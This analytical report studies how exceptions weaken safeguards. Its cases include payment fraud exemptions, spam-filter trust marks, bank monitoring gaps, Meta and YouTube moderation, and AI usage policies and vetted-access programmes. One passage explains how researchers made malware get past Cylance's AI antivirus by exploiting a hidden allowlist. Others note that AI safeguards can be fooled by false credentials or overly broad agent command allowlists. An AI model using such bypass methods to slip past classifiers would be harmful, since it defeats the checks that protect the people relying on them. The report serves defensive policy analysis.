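One questioner told the EBA that a single fraud rate for all payments would make the exemption much harder to use for larger amounts. Actual rates give some support to this concern, since a firm with the average 2024 fraud rate for remote card payments, 0.091%, would qualify only for the €100 limit. The comparison is rough because that average includes payments outside the rule.

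Two firms normally handle a card payment, one for the buyer and one for the seller. The EBA confirmed in another published answer that only the firm that wants to use the exemption needs a low enough fraud rate. The other firm may have a much higher fraud rate.

Under the suspension rule, a firm can exceed the fraud rate limit for about six months before it has to stop using the exemption, and a firm that is above the limit in one quarter and below it in the next may never have to stop. Firms can also lower their fraud rate by handling more safe payments, without reducing fraud.

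Even so, the results for remote cards are encouraging. Between early 2022 and late 2024, this exemption's share of unauthenticated remote card payments rose from 26% to 31%, while its fraud rate fell from 0.10% to 0.08%. The suspension rule or better risk analysis may have helped, but the published figures do not show how many firms had to stop using the exemption. The results were much worse for electronic money (prepaid digital funds). In 2024, fraud made up 0.142% of the value of remote e-money payments that firms exempted as low-risk, compared with 0.018% for e-money as a whole.

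Firms also have a financial reason to be careful, because a firm that skips the check becomes liable for unauthorised payments. This does not fully protect customers, who still bore 38% of reported card fraud losses in 2024, including losses on authenticated payments.

An AI company could copy the design by, for example, letting verified biology researchers ask questions that its classifier would normally block, and withdrawing the exemption if misuse exceeded a set rate. Misuse would be harder to measure than card fraud because there would be no cardholder to report it. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in 10,000 exempt conversations is harmful, the company would have to review about 30,000 of them, chosen at random, and find no harmful ones, assuming that the reviewers recognise every case. A tolerated rate also makes more sense for losses that are small, frequent and refundable.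 If a single misuse could kill many people, the company could not wait two quarters to see whether the rate fell.

### What the new EU rules change

The EU is replacing its payment law, but the new rules are not yet in force. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, approved its position by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026. Four days later, *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) noted that the European Parliament still had to hold its second reading. According to PwC Legal, the rules will apply 21 months after they enter into force.

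The compromise text that the Council of the EU circulated in April 2026 narrows the range of payments that fall outside the rule, where some of the highest fraud rates occur. Seller-initiated payments stay outside only to the extent that the payer is not involved in starting them. Mail and telephone orders stay outside only if the payer's payment firm carries out security checks that provide some form of authentication.

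The text also adds an exception for bank transfers that a payee requests under an agreement with the payer. The payer must authenticate when setting up the arrangement, but later amounts can vary, whereas the existing exemption for recurring payments requires the same amount each time. To balance this, payers can claim a refund within eight weeks if the agreement did not fix the exact amount and the payment was higher than they could reasonably have expected.

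Liability becomes more explicit. If the payer's firm or the seller's firm uses an exemption, the payer does not bear the loss from an unauthorised payment. If the seller's firm used it, that firm must compensate the payer's firm. This makes whoever benefits from skipping the check more likely to pay for the resulting loss.

The 2018 fraud thresholds for low-risk payments remain in force for now, as the text does not set new ones. It gives the EBA one year from the law's entry into force to draft new technical standards, including how to calculate fraud rates and divide fraud between the buyer's firm and the seller's. These standards could keep, change or add to the present exemptions, as long as each exemption is based on the level of risk, the amount or frequency of payment, the payment channel, or whether the payer is a consumer.

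## Incidents in which an exception was the way in

Incident reports can show how attackers got through an exception, which payment fraud rates cannot, but not how often this happens, because nobody reports an exception that caused no harm and some harmful ones go unnoticed. The cases that become public are probably also worse than average. In three of the cases below (a trust mark for email, customers' email allowlists and a bank's unmonitored transactions), harmful activity got through. For the other two, an AI antivirus program and a web firewall, the public accounts describe only what researchers found.

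### A trust mark that anyone could copy

In August 2002, a Californian company called Habeas launched a mark that identified email to spam filters as legitimate. The Irish Times' *US attorney looks for poetic justice in fight against spam* explains that the mark was for mail whose senders and recipients considered even one false positive unacceptable. It was a few lines of text, including a haiku, in the part of a message that readers don't normally see. Businesses could license it if they promised not to send spam. By April 2003, according to the legal news service Out-Law, the service was in use in more than 100 countries and several filters recognised the mark.

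Anyone could copy the text for free, so the only real barrier was legal. Habeas owned the copyright in the poem and a trademark in the other lines, and it promised to sue anyone who misused them. The Register (2003) reported Habeas's first lawsuits and its threat to pursue counterfeiters for "$1 million and more".

SpamAssassin, a free spam filter, adds points for signs of spam and subtracts them for signs of legitimate mail. By default, it treats a message as spam at 5 points. Version 2.6 subtracted 8 points for the Habeas mark, so a marked message could collect almost 13 points for signs of spam and still pass the filter. In SpamAssassin's *Bug 1589*, a contributor warned against letting any single rule become "an easy whitelist tool for spammers", but left Habeas off the list of rules to worry about because it was trusted.

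In January 2004, a spammer started putting the mark in advertisements for online pharmacies. The Register's *Beware the Habeas Joe Job* (2004) reported that the messages came from home internet connections that someone had probably hijacked with a virus. Habeas again promised to punish the spammer, but first had to identify them. The blog post *Habeas* (2004) advised users of another filter, SpamSieve, to stop honouring the mark. One reader replied that they still received legitimate mail with the mark, while another said all the marked mail they had ever received was spam.

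Developers of an email program discussed the problem in GNOME's *SA rules adjustment*. One pointed out that the 8-point reward came from tests on mail collected before this kind of spam appeared, when the mark was still a sign of legitimate mail. Testing an exception on past attacks can miss this kind of change. Users also reported that their filters had automatically learned from the forged messages to treat such mail as legitimate, so the exception was damaging other parts of the filter.

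SpamAssassin 3.0 kept the reward but gave it only to marked messages from senders on a list of Habeas users. It added 16 points to marked messages from known infringers, as SpamAssassin's list of tests shows. Spammers could no longer earn the reward just by copying the mark, but the filter now depended on Habeas to keep them off the list of users.

In SpamAssassin's *HABEAS_ACCREDITED_SOI gets -4.3, but habeas accredits spammers* (2008), a user complained that a later form of Habeas accreditation had taken 4.3 points off a spam message. The message scored 2.9 instead of 7.2, so with the default limit of 5, the accreditation would have sent it to the inbox instead of the junk folder. One user's complaint is little evidence of how reliable the list was in general.

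An AI safeguard that relaxes its rules for anyone who claims to be a doctor has the same weakness as the original mark, and it usually lacks even the threat of a lawsuit to deter false claims.

### Special treatment inside an AI antivirus program

CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product from a subsidiary of BlackBerry, used a neural network to score programs from −1000 (most malicious) to +1000 (most benign). In July 2019, the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber announced that the product favored files from a certain video game, and that attackers could alter malware to exploit this.

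SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance's AI-based AV solution by masking malware* reports that Cylance's programmers had put some of a game's files on an allowlist, "perhaps" to avoid false positives. Skylight had inferred the special treatment by studying the product. The CERT Coordination Center's notice about the flaw, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), also refers to unusual design choices that Cylance made "to achieve a white-listing functionality", but does not explain why Cylance wanted this.

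Exploiting the exception required little skill. According to the notice, the method worked on about 85% of the malicious files tested, compared with 50% in Cylance's own tests. News reports of Skylight's test on 384 files give rates from over 83% to almost 90%. In one case, the score of a well-known hacking tool rose from −852 to +999. CERT did not try to decide between 85% and 50%, because either figure meant an attacker could find a way through with little effort.

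Cylance objected to Skylight's description of the method as a "universal bypass". SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass* quotes the company as saying that the method got past one of the product's anti-malware components "in certain circumstances". The objection had some merit, since the method failed on some files and other components might still have stopped the malware. But the method worked on half the files in the company's own tests, so the weakness was serious.

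Skylight published its findings without first giving Cylance a chance to fix the problem, and Cylance began releasing a fix three days later. The company added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when a few features had too much influence, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. CERT Coordination Center expected these changes to stop the published method. But it thought the remaining features almost certainly left attackers enough room to find other methods, and it advised customers to add separate layers of detection.

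The success rates apply to one product in 2019, but newer AI safeguards could have exceptions hidden in a similar way. Customers could not have found this one in their settings because it was part of how the product scored files. A company that trains a classifier to stop flagging one kind of harmless request may also make it less likely to flag anything that looks similar. This works like an exception, but nobody wrote it down, so the company can find it only by testing.

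### Allowlists that Microsoft stopped obeying

In December 2020, Microsoft began, in stages, to override customers' allowlists when its mail service detected high-confidence phishing. It had concluded that customers' exceptions were letting in too much dangerous mail.

Saini (2021), in *Mastering Configuration in Defender for Office 365*, a series on Microsoft's blog, reported Microsoft's estimate that 20% of phishing emails reached users' mailboxes because of poorly configured policies, many of them old and long unreviewed. None of the other cases comes as close to measuring frequency. Saini does not explain how Microsoft made the estimate, and the wording leaves some doubt about whether it means 20% of all phishing emails or 20% of those that reached mailboxes. Microsoft was also using the figure to justify a change to its product.

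Saini gives three examples of how far customers had gone:

- A European organisation let mail from 198 domains bypass the filters.
- An Indian firm exempted more than 900 web addresses a week from a service that tests suspicious links.
- An Asian company let more than 50,000 known phishing addresses through.

More phishing reached users in all three cases. An exception like the European organisation's could help anyone able to send mail from an allowed domain or convincingly imitate one.

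Many customers had carried their exceptions over from earlier versions of Microsoft's mail software, some of them a decade old or more. Saini explains that when customers wrote these exceptions, the worst likely result was that some spam would get through. In a case of policy drift, the same exceptions later let in phishing messages that criminals used to take over accounts and commit larger frauds.

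Microsoft could see the problem because its filter still classified each message before the exception took effect. The service therefore had a record of messages it had identified as dangerous but delivered on a customer's instructions. An exception in a Sigma security rule leaves no such record. The operator of an AI safeguard could copy Microsoft's approach by running the classifier on exempt requests and recording the results without blocking the requests.

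Microsoft's *Secure by default* gives several reasons for overriding customers' lists of allowed senders and domains. The company had found that the lists were "too broad" and did more harm than good. Its filter rarely classified legitimate mail as high-confidence phishing, so customers had little need for exceptions to that classification. Microsoft also chose to quarantine high-confidence phishing messages because users were 30 times as likely to click a malicious link in the junk folder as in quarantine.

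Microsoft stopped obeying customers' exceptions for dangerous messages in stages, because some customers had good reasons to receive them. By April 2021, it was ignoring allowed senders, domains and network addresses for malware and high-confidence phishing. It still obeyed mail-flow rules, a more general way for administrators to control delivery. According to Saini, these rules accounted for about 60% of the high-confidence phishing that customers' exceptions covered. Some companies used them to send their staff fake phishing messages for training, and others used them to deliver reported messages to their security team. Microsoft planned to introduce a separate, narrower exception for each use in July and to stop obeying the general rules in August.

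Customers can still ask Microsoft to allow a message that it has blocked by mistake. The resulting exceptions for domains, addresses, files and links last 30 days by default, during which Microsoft learns from them and either removes or extends them. Exceptions for senders that appear to be forged never expire by default. Despite the override, the old allowlists can still let high-confidence phishing through if a customer's mail passes through another company's filter before it reaches Microsoft.

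Microsoft also gave customers a tool that compares their settings with its recommendations. In about a year, more than 26,000 organisations used it to make 290,000 changes. Saini does not say how many of these changes removed an exception, but people seem willing to revise old settings if someone points them out and makes the change easy.

### A firewall exception wider than its reason

Cloudflare's service sits between websites and their visitors and blocks many kinds of attack. In January 2026, the company disclosed a flaw in an exception to its firewall. In *How we mitigated a vulnerability in Cloudflare's ACME validation logic*, Deshpande, Mitchell and Garofalo explain that the exception was for requests from certificate authorities, which issue the certificates browsers use to recognise secure websites. Before issuing a certificate, an authority may check that the applicant controls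 the site by looking for a code at a set address on it. Firewall features could interfere with this check and prevent a site from renewing its certificate, so Cloudflare switched some of them off for these requests.

This was reasonable as long as Cloudflare answered the request itself, because nothing then reached the customer's server. But the software did not check that the code belonged to the website in the request, so someone with a code for one site could send a request to another site's server without the usual firewall checks.

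Researchers from the security firm FearsOff reported the flaw on 13 October 2025 through Cloudflare's bug bounty programme. Cloudflare now switches the features off only when the code is valid for the site in the request, which is the only case where it has an answer to send back. This narrower exception still lets certificate authorities do their checks.

Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had abused the flaw. That is reassuring but not conclusive, because the exception switched off some features that might have detected an attack. An attacker whose request got through would still have needed a weakness in the customer's own server to do any damage.

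Since 2025, vendors of AI coding agents have published security advisories about similar mistakes, in which a list of commands an agent could run without asking allowed more than the vendor intended.

### Transactions that a bank did not monitor

American banks must look for signs of money laundering and report suspicious transactions. At TD Bank, the country's tenth-largest bank, software compared transactions with a set of rules and sent alerts to analysts. As early as 2008, the bank began to leave whole types of transaction out. The US Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts*, which the bank accepted as part of its guilty plea in October 2024, explains what the exclusions covered from about 2011:

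- all domestic payments through the automated network that American banks use for wages and bills
- most checks
- transfers between accounts at the bank
- numerous other types of transaction

Between January 2018 and April 2024, the software did not check 92% of transactions by number and 74% by value. These 14.6 billion transactions were worth more than $18.3 trillion and included both lower-risk and higher-risk activity. Any customer could use an excluded type of transaction, so using these exceptions took almost no effort.

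The original reason for them is unclear. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024), from the US Treasury's financial crimes agency, states that the bank told a regulator it had historically rated the automated payments as low-risk. The bank later found no documents to support this. (TD Bank neither admits nor denies the parts of FinCEN's account that go beyond its guilty plea.)

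Cost helps explain why the exclusions lasted. The bank expected its anti-money-laundering department to keep its budget flat. It made few changes to its monitoring rules, and almost all were meant to reduce the number of alerts and therefore the cost of reviewing them. Between 2014 and 2022 it removed at least nine rules and added none.

TD Bank's exceptions did not give staff more time to check the remaining alerts, which is one way exceptions can improve a safeguard. The software skipped most transactions but still produced more alerts than staff could handle. FinCEN describes large backlogs from 2016 to 2019, and in 2019 a consultant found that outdated settings were producing so many alerts that staff had trouble focusing on high-risk customers.

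Some employees knew about the gap long before the authorities acted. In 2012 they proposed monitoring the automated payments, but an executive rejected the idea. Another employee raised the issue in 2019 and 2020, without success. The bank never systematically reviewed the exclusions after 2008. According to FinCEN, the bank's regular assessments even began to list the automated payments as monitored, although only international ones were. Nobody had tested which transactions the software checked.

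One money-laundering group benefited from an exclusion. From March 2021, it deposited more than $122 million in cash in one account at the bank and quickly moved about $120 million of it to its other accounts there. The bank had rules to detect money transferred soon after a deposit, but they did not cover transfers between accounts at the bank, so none of these transfers produced an alert.

The bank's failure to switch a rule back on may have mattered just as much. In about 2011, it had switched off its rule for large cash deposits by businesses, intending to adjust it, but left it off until late 2022. The US Department of Justice estimates that this rule would have produced about 161 alerts on the group's main account, so the bank could have noticed the group even with the exclusion in place.

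The bank's failures allowed three networks to launder more than $670 million, but most of that money had little to do with the exclusions. The largest network moved about $474 million, mainly by depositing cash in branches and withdrawing it through official checks and wire transfers. Its leader gave bank employees more than $57,000 in gift cards. He had tried many banks and used TD Bank most because its policies were by far the most permissive, which fits the idea that attackers choose the easiest way in. The Statement of Facts does not show that he or any other launderer knew which transactions the software ignored.

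FinCEN describes a separate investment fraud that moved more than $300 million through the bank between 2018 and 2023. Nearly half of its about 3,000 suspicious transactions involved checks that the bank was not properly monitoring, but those checks were worth only a little over $40 million.

Another gap came from Zelle, a service for sending money to other people, which TD Bank started to offer in 2017. In 2020, the bank added Zelle payments to two existing rules for larger transfers, but Zelle's own limits made the rules' thresholds almost impossible to reach. Executives still told a regulator in 2021 that the bank was monitoring Zelle with these rules. An AI company could make the same mistake by extending an old classifier to a new feature without checking that it ever flags anything there. No list of exceptions would show the gap, because the feature would be recorded as covered.

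The scale of the exclusions became clear in 2023, when the bank compared its monitoring software with a planned replacement. In one presentation, executives saw an estimate that the new system would cover an extra $220 billion of transactions a month. The bank expected to need almost three times as many staff to handle the work, but according to FinCEN it took no steps to reduce the risk until a regulator learned of the gap.

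The US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.* puts the penalties in the criminal case at $1.8 billion. The bank must also improve its controls and pay for an independent monitor to check its progress. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, fined the bank another $450 million and capped its total assets. The OCC (2024) also ordered a review of past transactions for suspicious activity the bank had missed.

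## What content policies and internal documents record

TD Bank's software could immediately identify excluded transaction types, but someone usually has to judge whether an exception in a content policy applies. The decision may depend on the content's purpose, the speaker or the public interest. A video platform that bans graphic violence may allow it in a documentary, and a social network may leave up a politician's offensive post because voters should know about it. The same written exception therefore lets more through if the people applying it become more lenient or receive more cases.

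Other changes are easy to mistake for new exceptions. Suppose a website bans insults. Adding "except in satire" creates a new exception. Narrowing the ban to cover only insults to private individuals is a deliberate change to the rule. Telling moderators to wait for three complaints before acting loosens enforcement without changing the policy's text. All three leave more insults online, but comparing versions of the policy would reveal only the first two.

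### Who gets a judge: Meta's cross-check programme

Meta's cross-check program is meant to prevent the most damaging wrongful removals by giving some posts extra review first. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, examined the program in 2022. At the time, Meta was trying to remove or restrict about 100 million posts a day on Facebook and Instagram. The Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program* points out that even with 99% accuracy, Meta would have made a million mistakes a day.

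Posts enter the programme in two ways. The first is through lists Meta keeps of politicians, news organisations, advertisers, celebrities and others. A post by anyone on these lists normally stays up until specialised staff confirm that it breaks the rules. It may go through up to five reviews, stopping as soon as one reviewer finds it acceptable. The second way, introduced in 2021, is open to posts by anyone. An algorithm selects them based on how sensitive the topic is, how many people are likely to see the post and how likely it is that the first decision was wrong.

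At Meta, only specialised staff can keep a post up because it is newsworthy, or because it breaks the letter of a policy but not its spirit. About 0.01% of the posts that Meta had identified for removal or restriction reached these staff through its cross-check system. Meta told the Oversight Board that the same policies applied to everyone, but only users on its cross-check lists were guaranteed a reviewer who could apply all of them.

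The extra reviews were slow. Decisions on posts from listed users took more than five days on average, and about 12 days for users in the United States. One post waited 222 days. Since most people see a post soon after it appears, a late removal prevents little harm. In one case, a Brazilian football star posted intimate images of someone without their consent, and people viewed the video 56 million times before Meta removed it. Meta blamed the delay on a backlog. It did not disable the account, although that was the normal penalty.

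Meta judged cross-check by its overturn rate, the share of flagged posts that reviewers found acceptable. For listed users, the rate varied from 30% to 90% within about a year. Cross-check mostly saved legitimate posts from removal when the rate was 90%, but when it was 30%, seven in ten of the posts that stayed up during review broke the rules. The overturn rate also rises when reviewers become more lenient, so a higher rate does not necessarily mean that decisions became more accurate. Meta gave the Board no evidence that it measured accuracy separately.

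Protecting listed users also made mistakes more likely for other users. Reviewers had to handle listed users' posts first and often ran out of time for the posts the algorithm had selected. If nobody reviewed one of these within two to four days, Meta went ahead with the original decision, such as removal. Reviewers found that 70% to 80% of the ones they did review were acceptable, so many of the rest probably were too. The share may be lower among the unreviewed posts, because the algorithm moved likely mistakes up the queue.

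Meta described cross-check as a way to protect people such as journalists in war zones and members of marginalised groups who repost abuse to condemn it. The Board concluded that the programme served business concerns more directly. Advertisers could qualify by spending enough, and Meta gave the highest priority to accounts whose complaints might reach its chief executive. The United States and Canada had 9% of Facebook's monthly users but 20% of the listed accounts and 42% of the posts reviewed because of the lists. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, told the Board that a system like cross-check was valuable and arguably necessary, but that Meta had to be far more open about it.

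Meta also had an exemption called a "technical correction", which automatically stopped it from enforcing a particular policy against a particular account. For example, a correction might exempt a reputable publisher that posted so often that the spam filter flagged it by mistake. Each correction was narrow, but different teams could give different corrections to the same account. Meta admitted that these had combined to shield some accounts from a wide range of enforcement. Anyone who reviewed the corrections one at a time could have approved them all without noticing their combined effect.

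### What Meta changed

Meta agreed to adopt 26 of the Oversight Board's 32 recommendations at least in part, according to Engadget's *Meta agrees to change VIP 'cross-check' program*. The Board's *Q2 2023 Transparency Report* records that Meta had cut the list of technical corrections by 55% by mid-2023. Meta had also cleared the backlog of posts from listed users. For 90% of cases from the first half of 2023, it reached a decision in 96% less time than in the previous six months. These improvements followed a former employee's leak, press coverage and the Board's inquiry, which fits the prediction that removals come in batches after incidents or audits.

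Meta now audits most of the cross-check lists every year. It reviews some former officials and other civic figures only every three years because it considers their status more stable. If an account keeps breaking the rules, Meta may audit it sooner but will not take it off the list for that reason alone. It argues that a wrongful removal can be just as damaging when the account has broken the rules before.

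Meta refused to publicly mark the accounts that its cross-check program protects or to let users apply for protection, because it thought both would help people game the system. It also declined to publish how many views rule-breaking posts receive while they wait for review, which would be the most direct measure of the harm the program causes.

Pressure to protect more people has continued. *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2025) explains that in March 2025, the cross-check teams asked the Board how they could cover more users. After these talks, Meta invested more in a system that has several people review the same content before a final decision. This may reduce mistakes without adding names to a list.

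### YouTube's public-interest exception

YouTube has long made an exception for videos that break its rules but have educational, documentary, scientific or artistic value. In December 2024, it widened the exception through training material for moderators, without announcing the change. *YouTube loosens rules guiding the moderation of videos* (2025), a New York Times article republished by The Star, describes the new instructions, which let moderators keep a public-interest video if up to half of it breaks the rules. Previously, they removed such a video if a quarter of it did.

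The exception was broad, because "public interest" included discussions of elections, race, gender, abortion, immigration and many other subjects. YouTube also loosened enforcement by telling moderators who were unsure about a video to ask their superiors instead of removing it.

One example in the training material was a video that falsely claimed Covid vaccines alter people's genes. YouTube's staff decided it should stay up because it covered recent government decisions about vaccines and did not explicitly advise against vaccination. In another, a speaker imagined a former South Korean president being put in a guillotine. The staff considered the risk of harm low because the wish was not feasible, and most of the video, which ran more than three hours, discussed the president's impeachment and arrest.

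Some exceptions had good reasons. During the pandemic, YouTube had removed recordings of local council meetings and a discussion between Florida's governor and a panel of scientists. People may need to see what officials say even when it is false. But the exception can also cover a commentator who mixes news with false claims. The New York Times noted that the exception also helped YouTube avoid attacks from politicians.

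YouTube removed 22% more videos for hate and abuse in early 2025 than a year earlier. The wider exception could still have had a substantial effect, because users may have uploaded more such videos, and YouTube might have removed even more under the old limit.

YouTube's public guidelines did not reflect the internal change until about a year later. *YouTube details out criteria for educational, artistic, and public interest exceptions* (Naidu, 2025) records that on 4 December 2025 YouTube added public-interest content, such as parliamentary proceedings and campaign speeches, to the exceptions in several of its policies. Someone who compared only the public versions would have dated the change a year too late and might have mistaken it for a clarification.

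### Meta's 2025 hate speech rewrite

On 7 January 2025, Meta rewrote its hate speech policy and renamed it "hateful conduct". In *Meta removes many hate speech protections*, Schneider (2025) compared the old and new versions for Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes to companies' terms. The comparison draws on the Platform Governance Archive, a research collection of platforms' policies, and lists new permissions separately from deleted bans.

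Some changes added exceptions to rules that otherwise stayed in place. Meta still banned insults about people's mental characteristics, but Poynter (2025) notes that Meta now allowed allegations of mental illness based on gender or sexual orientation. It also allowed arguments for excluding people from military, police and teaching jobs because of their gender. Other changes removed bans entirely, including those on denying that a group of people exists and on blaming people for spreading Covid-19.

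An exception can single out particular groups rather than affecting everyone, as deleting a ban can. Axios' *Meta's new policies open gate to hate* (2025) reports that Meta's new exceptions let users target women, immigrants, and gay and transgender people in ways the company still prohibited for other groups.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company wanted to remove restrictions on subjects like immigration and gender that were "out of touch with mainstream discourse". The digital-rights group EFF objected that the new policy would allow dehumanizing statements about vulnerable groups. Neither argument depends on data about what users posted after the change.

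Comparing versions of a policy can also mislead. Schneider lists comparisons of Black people to farm equipment as newly permitted, but The Independent noticed that Meta had only moved the ban on them to another part of the policy. The newspaper also explains that the public policy summarises much more detailed instructions for moderators, which Meta usually keeps secret. A ban that disappears from the summary may therefore remain in the instructions.

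Meta's public change log lists 25 dated versions of the hate speech policy from May 2018 to February 2024, about one every three months. Researchers could count the exceptions in each version to see whether they accumulated, as Dhananjeyan and Kumaran did for the Sigma security rules. The count would still miss changes like YouTube's, which began in training material.

### How much fraud Meta tolerated from advertisers

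Meta's treatment of advertisers shows how far enforcement can vary under the same policy. In November 2025, Reuters described internal Meta documents about scam advertising, in an investigation reproduced in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Meta would not block a small advertiser for promoting financial fraud until it had flagged the advertiser at least eight times. Some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes without losing access. This amounted to an exemption for big spenders, although the ban on fraudulent ads still formally applied to them.

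Meta banned an advertiser only if its software estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. In the simplest decision model, that threshold makes sense if wrongly banning one honest advertiser is as bad as failing to ban 19 fraudulent ones (0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19). Meta charged suspicious advertisers below the threshold more for their ads. Meta said that tests of this penalty showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue.

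Cost also limited enforcement. According to a February 2025 document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue. Meta's spokesman denied that this was a hard limit. He said the documents gave a distorted picture and user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months.

Some scams stayed up because Meta's rules were too narrow. Police in Singapore sent the company 146 examples of scams, and its staff found that only 23% broke its policies. The rest broke "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". Cross-check reviewers, by contrast, could use the spirit of a policy to keep up a post that broke its letter.

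Meta's advertising business in China offers the clearest sign that enforcement matters. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut the share of Chinese advertising revenue that came from scams and other banned ads from 19% to 9%. Meta then disbanded the team, which it said was always meant to be temporary, and let new Chinese advertising agencies join again. By mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Other changes may have contributed, but the size and timing of the swings suggest that the team had a large effect.

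Fortune (2025), summarising the Reuters investigation, reports that more than 75% of harmful ad spending came from accounts covered by special protections that Meta gave its partners. This does not prove that the protections attracted fraud, because the same accounts may also have been responsible for about 75% of all ad spending.

### Carve-outs in Meta's chatbot standards

In August 2025, Reuters reported on Meta's internal rules for its AI chatbots, a document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Meta confirmed the document was genuine, according to Computing's *Meta's AI guidelines allowed chatbots to engage in sexualised chats with minors*.

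Meta's AI standards prohibited hate speech but allowed the chatbot to write statements that demean people for characteristics such as race. Dawn's *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* gives a permitted example, a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Meta's public policy defines hateful conduct as a direct attack on people because of such characteristics, so the exception allowed much of what the ban was meant to prevent.

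This permission covered a plain argument for racial inferiority, without requiring a purpose such as fiction or education. A model that can never write anything bigoted is less useful to a novelist or a teacher who wants examples for a class, but an exception for those uses could require such a purpose.

The standards also let the chatbot produce false content if it clearly stated that the content was untrue. This allows satire and fiction, but anyone can copy the text and pass it on without the warning.

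The most widely criticised passage allowed romantic or "sensual" conversations with children. Meta removed it after Reuters asked about it. The passage was a separate permission, not an exception to a ban, so a review of exceptions might have missed it. According to Global News, Meta said it had not revised other passages Reuters had questioned, and it declined to release the updated document. The Decoder (2025) later reported that Meta had changed its chatbots to block romantic conversations with teenagers and conversations about self-harm.

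### Counting exceptions in Anthropic's usage policy

AI companies also publish policies for their users, and comparing versions shows how the written exceptions have changed. The count below compares Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect that June, with the version in force in late November 2026.

The count follows these rules:

- It covers only the "Universal Usage Standards", the bans that apply to every user.
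- An exception is a sentence, clause or bullet point that expressly permits something a ban might otherwise cover, using words like "except" or "does not prohibit".
- An exception is reworded, not new, if the earlier version permitted the same activity in different words.
- Conditions such as "without consent" do not count, because they are part of the definition of the banned activity.

| Change | Number | What the exceptions permit |
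|---|---|---|
| Added | 5 | Authorised security research; clearly disclosed parody, satire or fiction; emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons; tracking that people have agreed to; a group of uses that includes journalism and content moderation |
| Removed | 2 | Back-office work for law enforcement; data analysis to find missing persons |
| Reworded | 0 | None |

From 2024 to 2026, the number of exceptions rose from two to five and the number of listed bans rose from 68 to 88. That is an increase from about 3 exceptions per 100 bans to about 6. With so few exceptions, the result depends heavily on how they are counted. If each of the five uses in the last group counted separately, the 2026 policy would have nine exceptions.

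Most of the new exceptions probably permit little that the old policy banned. For example, the 2024 ban on tracking people already applied only to tracking without their consent. Anthropic added the security exception when it replaced two general bans on breaking into computer systems with eight more specific ones. When it announced the new cybersecurity section in 2025, it said it would continue to support work such as finding vulnerabilities with the system owner's consent. The exception therefore made wider coverage workable, as some of the edits to the Sigma rules did. Emotion recognition is the clearest case of loosening, because the 2024 policy banned it without exception.

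In 2024, Anthropic banned all official law enforcement uses except two. Those exceptions disappeared because the newer policy replaced the general ban with prohibitions on particular uses, such as predictive policing and decisions about whom to investigate or arrest. Some uses became easier to justify under the new wording, and others became more clearly forbidden. In 2025, Gizmodo reported that American law enforcement agencies, including the FBI, felt the policy was stopping them from using Anthropic's models as they wished. The report does not show that their complaints caused the change.

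The count also misses some loosening. The 2024 policy banned using Claude to score people by their trustworthiness or social behavior. The newer one bans this only when it happens "without notification or their consent". That condition works like an exception, but the counting rule leaves it out. Anthropic also dropped its universal bans on political lobbying and on campaigning for candidates, while adding more detailed bans on deceptive political content. A count of exceptions would not include these deliberate changes.

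Other exceptions are outside the policy. Both versions allow Anthropic to agree on different restrictions with government customers if it considers the safeguards adequate. Anthropic said in 2024 that it had written a set of contractual exceptions for carefully selected government agencies. It could add or withdraw many such exceptions without changing the public text.

Researchers could make a similar comparison with OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI has said it plans to publish new versions regularly in a public repository. Its *Model Release Notes* lists changes made in August 2026, including clearer principles for conversations with teenagers and the removal of outdated guidance for older models. The removal is a small sign that companies sometimes delete old provisions. But researchers would have to compare the texts themselves, because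 a note that OpenAI clarified a principle does not show whether the models may now do more or less.

### Exemptions for vetted users

Security researchers look for the same weaknesses that criminals do, and biologists may need to discuss dangerous organisms. Anthropic and OpenAI give approved users in these fields access that others do not have.

Users can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program, which each have their own eligibility criteria. Approval can relax the safeguards that block answers in real time, but the usage policy still applies. For example, an approved security researcher needs the owner's permission to test a system. Anthropic continues to monitor for violations and can limit or suspend a user's access.

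OpenAI's *Changelog* describes two tiers of exemption in its Daybreak programme, Blue and Red, for approved defenders working in "explicitly authorized engagements". It recommends starting with Blue for most defensive work, such as finding vulnerabilities with a general-purpose model.

OpenAI offers a specialised biology model called GPT-Rosalind. Approval for "Discovery" does not include access to "Research", according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which reposts the company's announcements. In business workspaces, the newer Research model is off until an administrator enables it for approved users.

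These exemptions are harder for an attacker to obtain than ones granted to any user who claims to be a researcher. But approving a person does not show what each request is for. An approved user may become dishonest, and someone else may get into the account. An AI company also has difficulty checking whether a system's owner has given permission, because that agreement is usually between two outside parties.

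Vetted access, like cross-check, gives more freedom to people on a list. Users can apply for Anthropic's programmes, whereas Meta decided against accepting applications because it considered them too easy to exploit. An application process can reach independent researchers the company would not have found itself. It also lets criminals apply, so its safety depends on how well the company checks applicants and how quickly it can detect misuse after approval.

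## Controlled tests of AI safeguards

No published study appears to have added exceptions to an AI safeguard one at a time and measured both false positives and successful attacks after each addition. Such an experiment could show how exceptions affect the safeguard, whereas old versions of a policy show only which exceptions a company wrote.

*Constitutional Classifiers* describes the closest experiment to a test of how exceptions erode safeguards. Anthropic trained classifiers to block help with chemical weapons, using examples that an AI model wrote from a "constitution", a plain-English list of prohibited and permitted topics. The permitted topics included high-school chemistry, laboratory safety and very basic information about chemical weapons. They work much like exceptions, although the classifiers learn from the examples and do not read the list itself.

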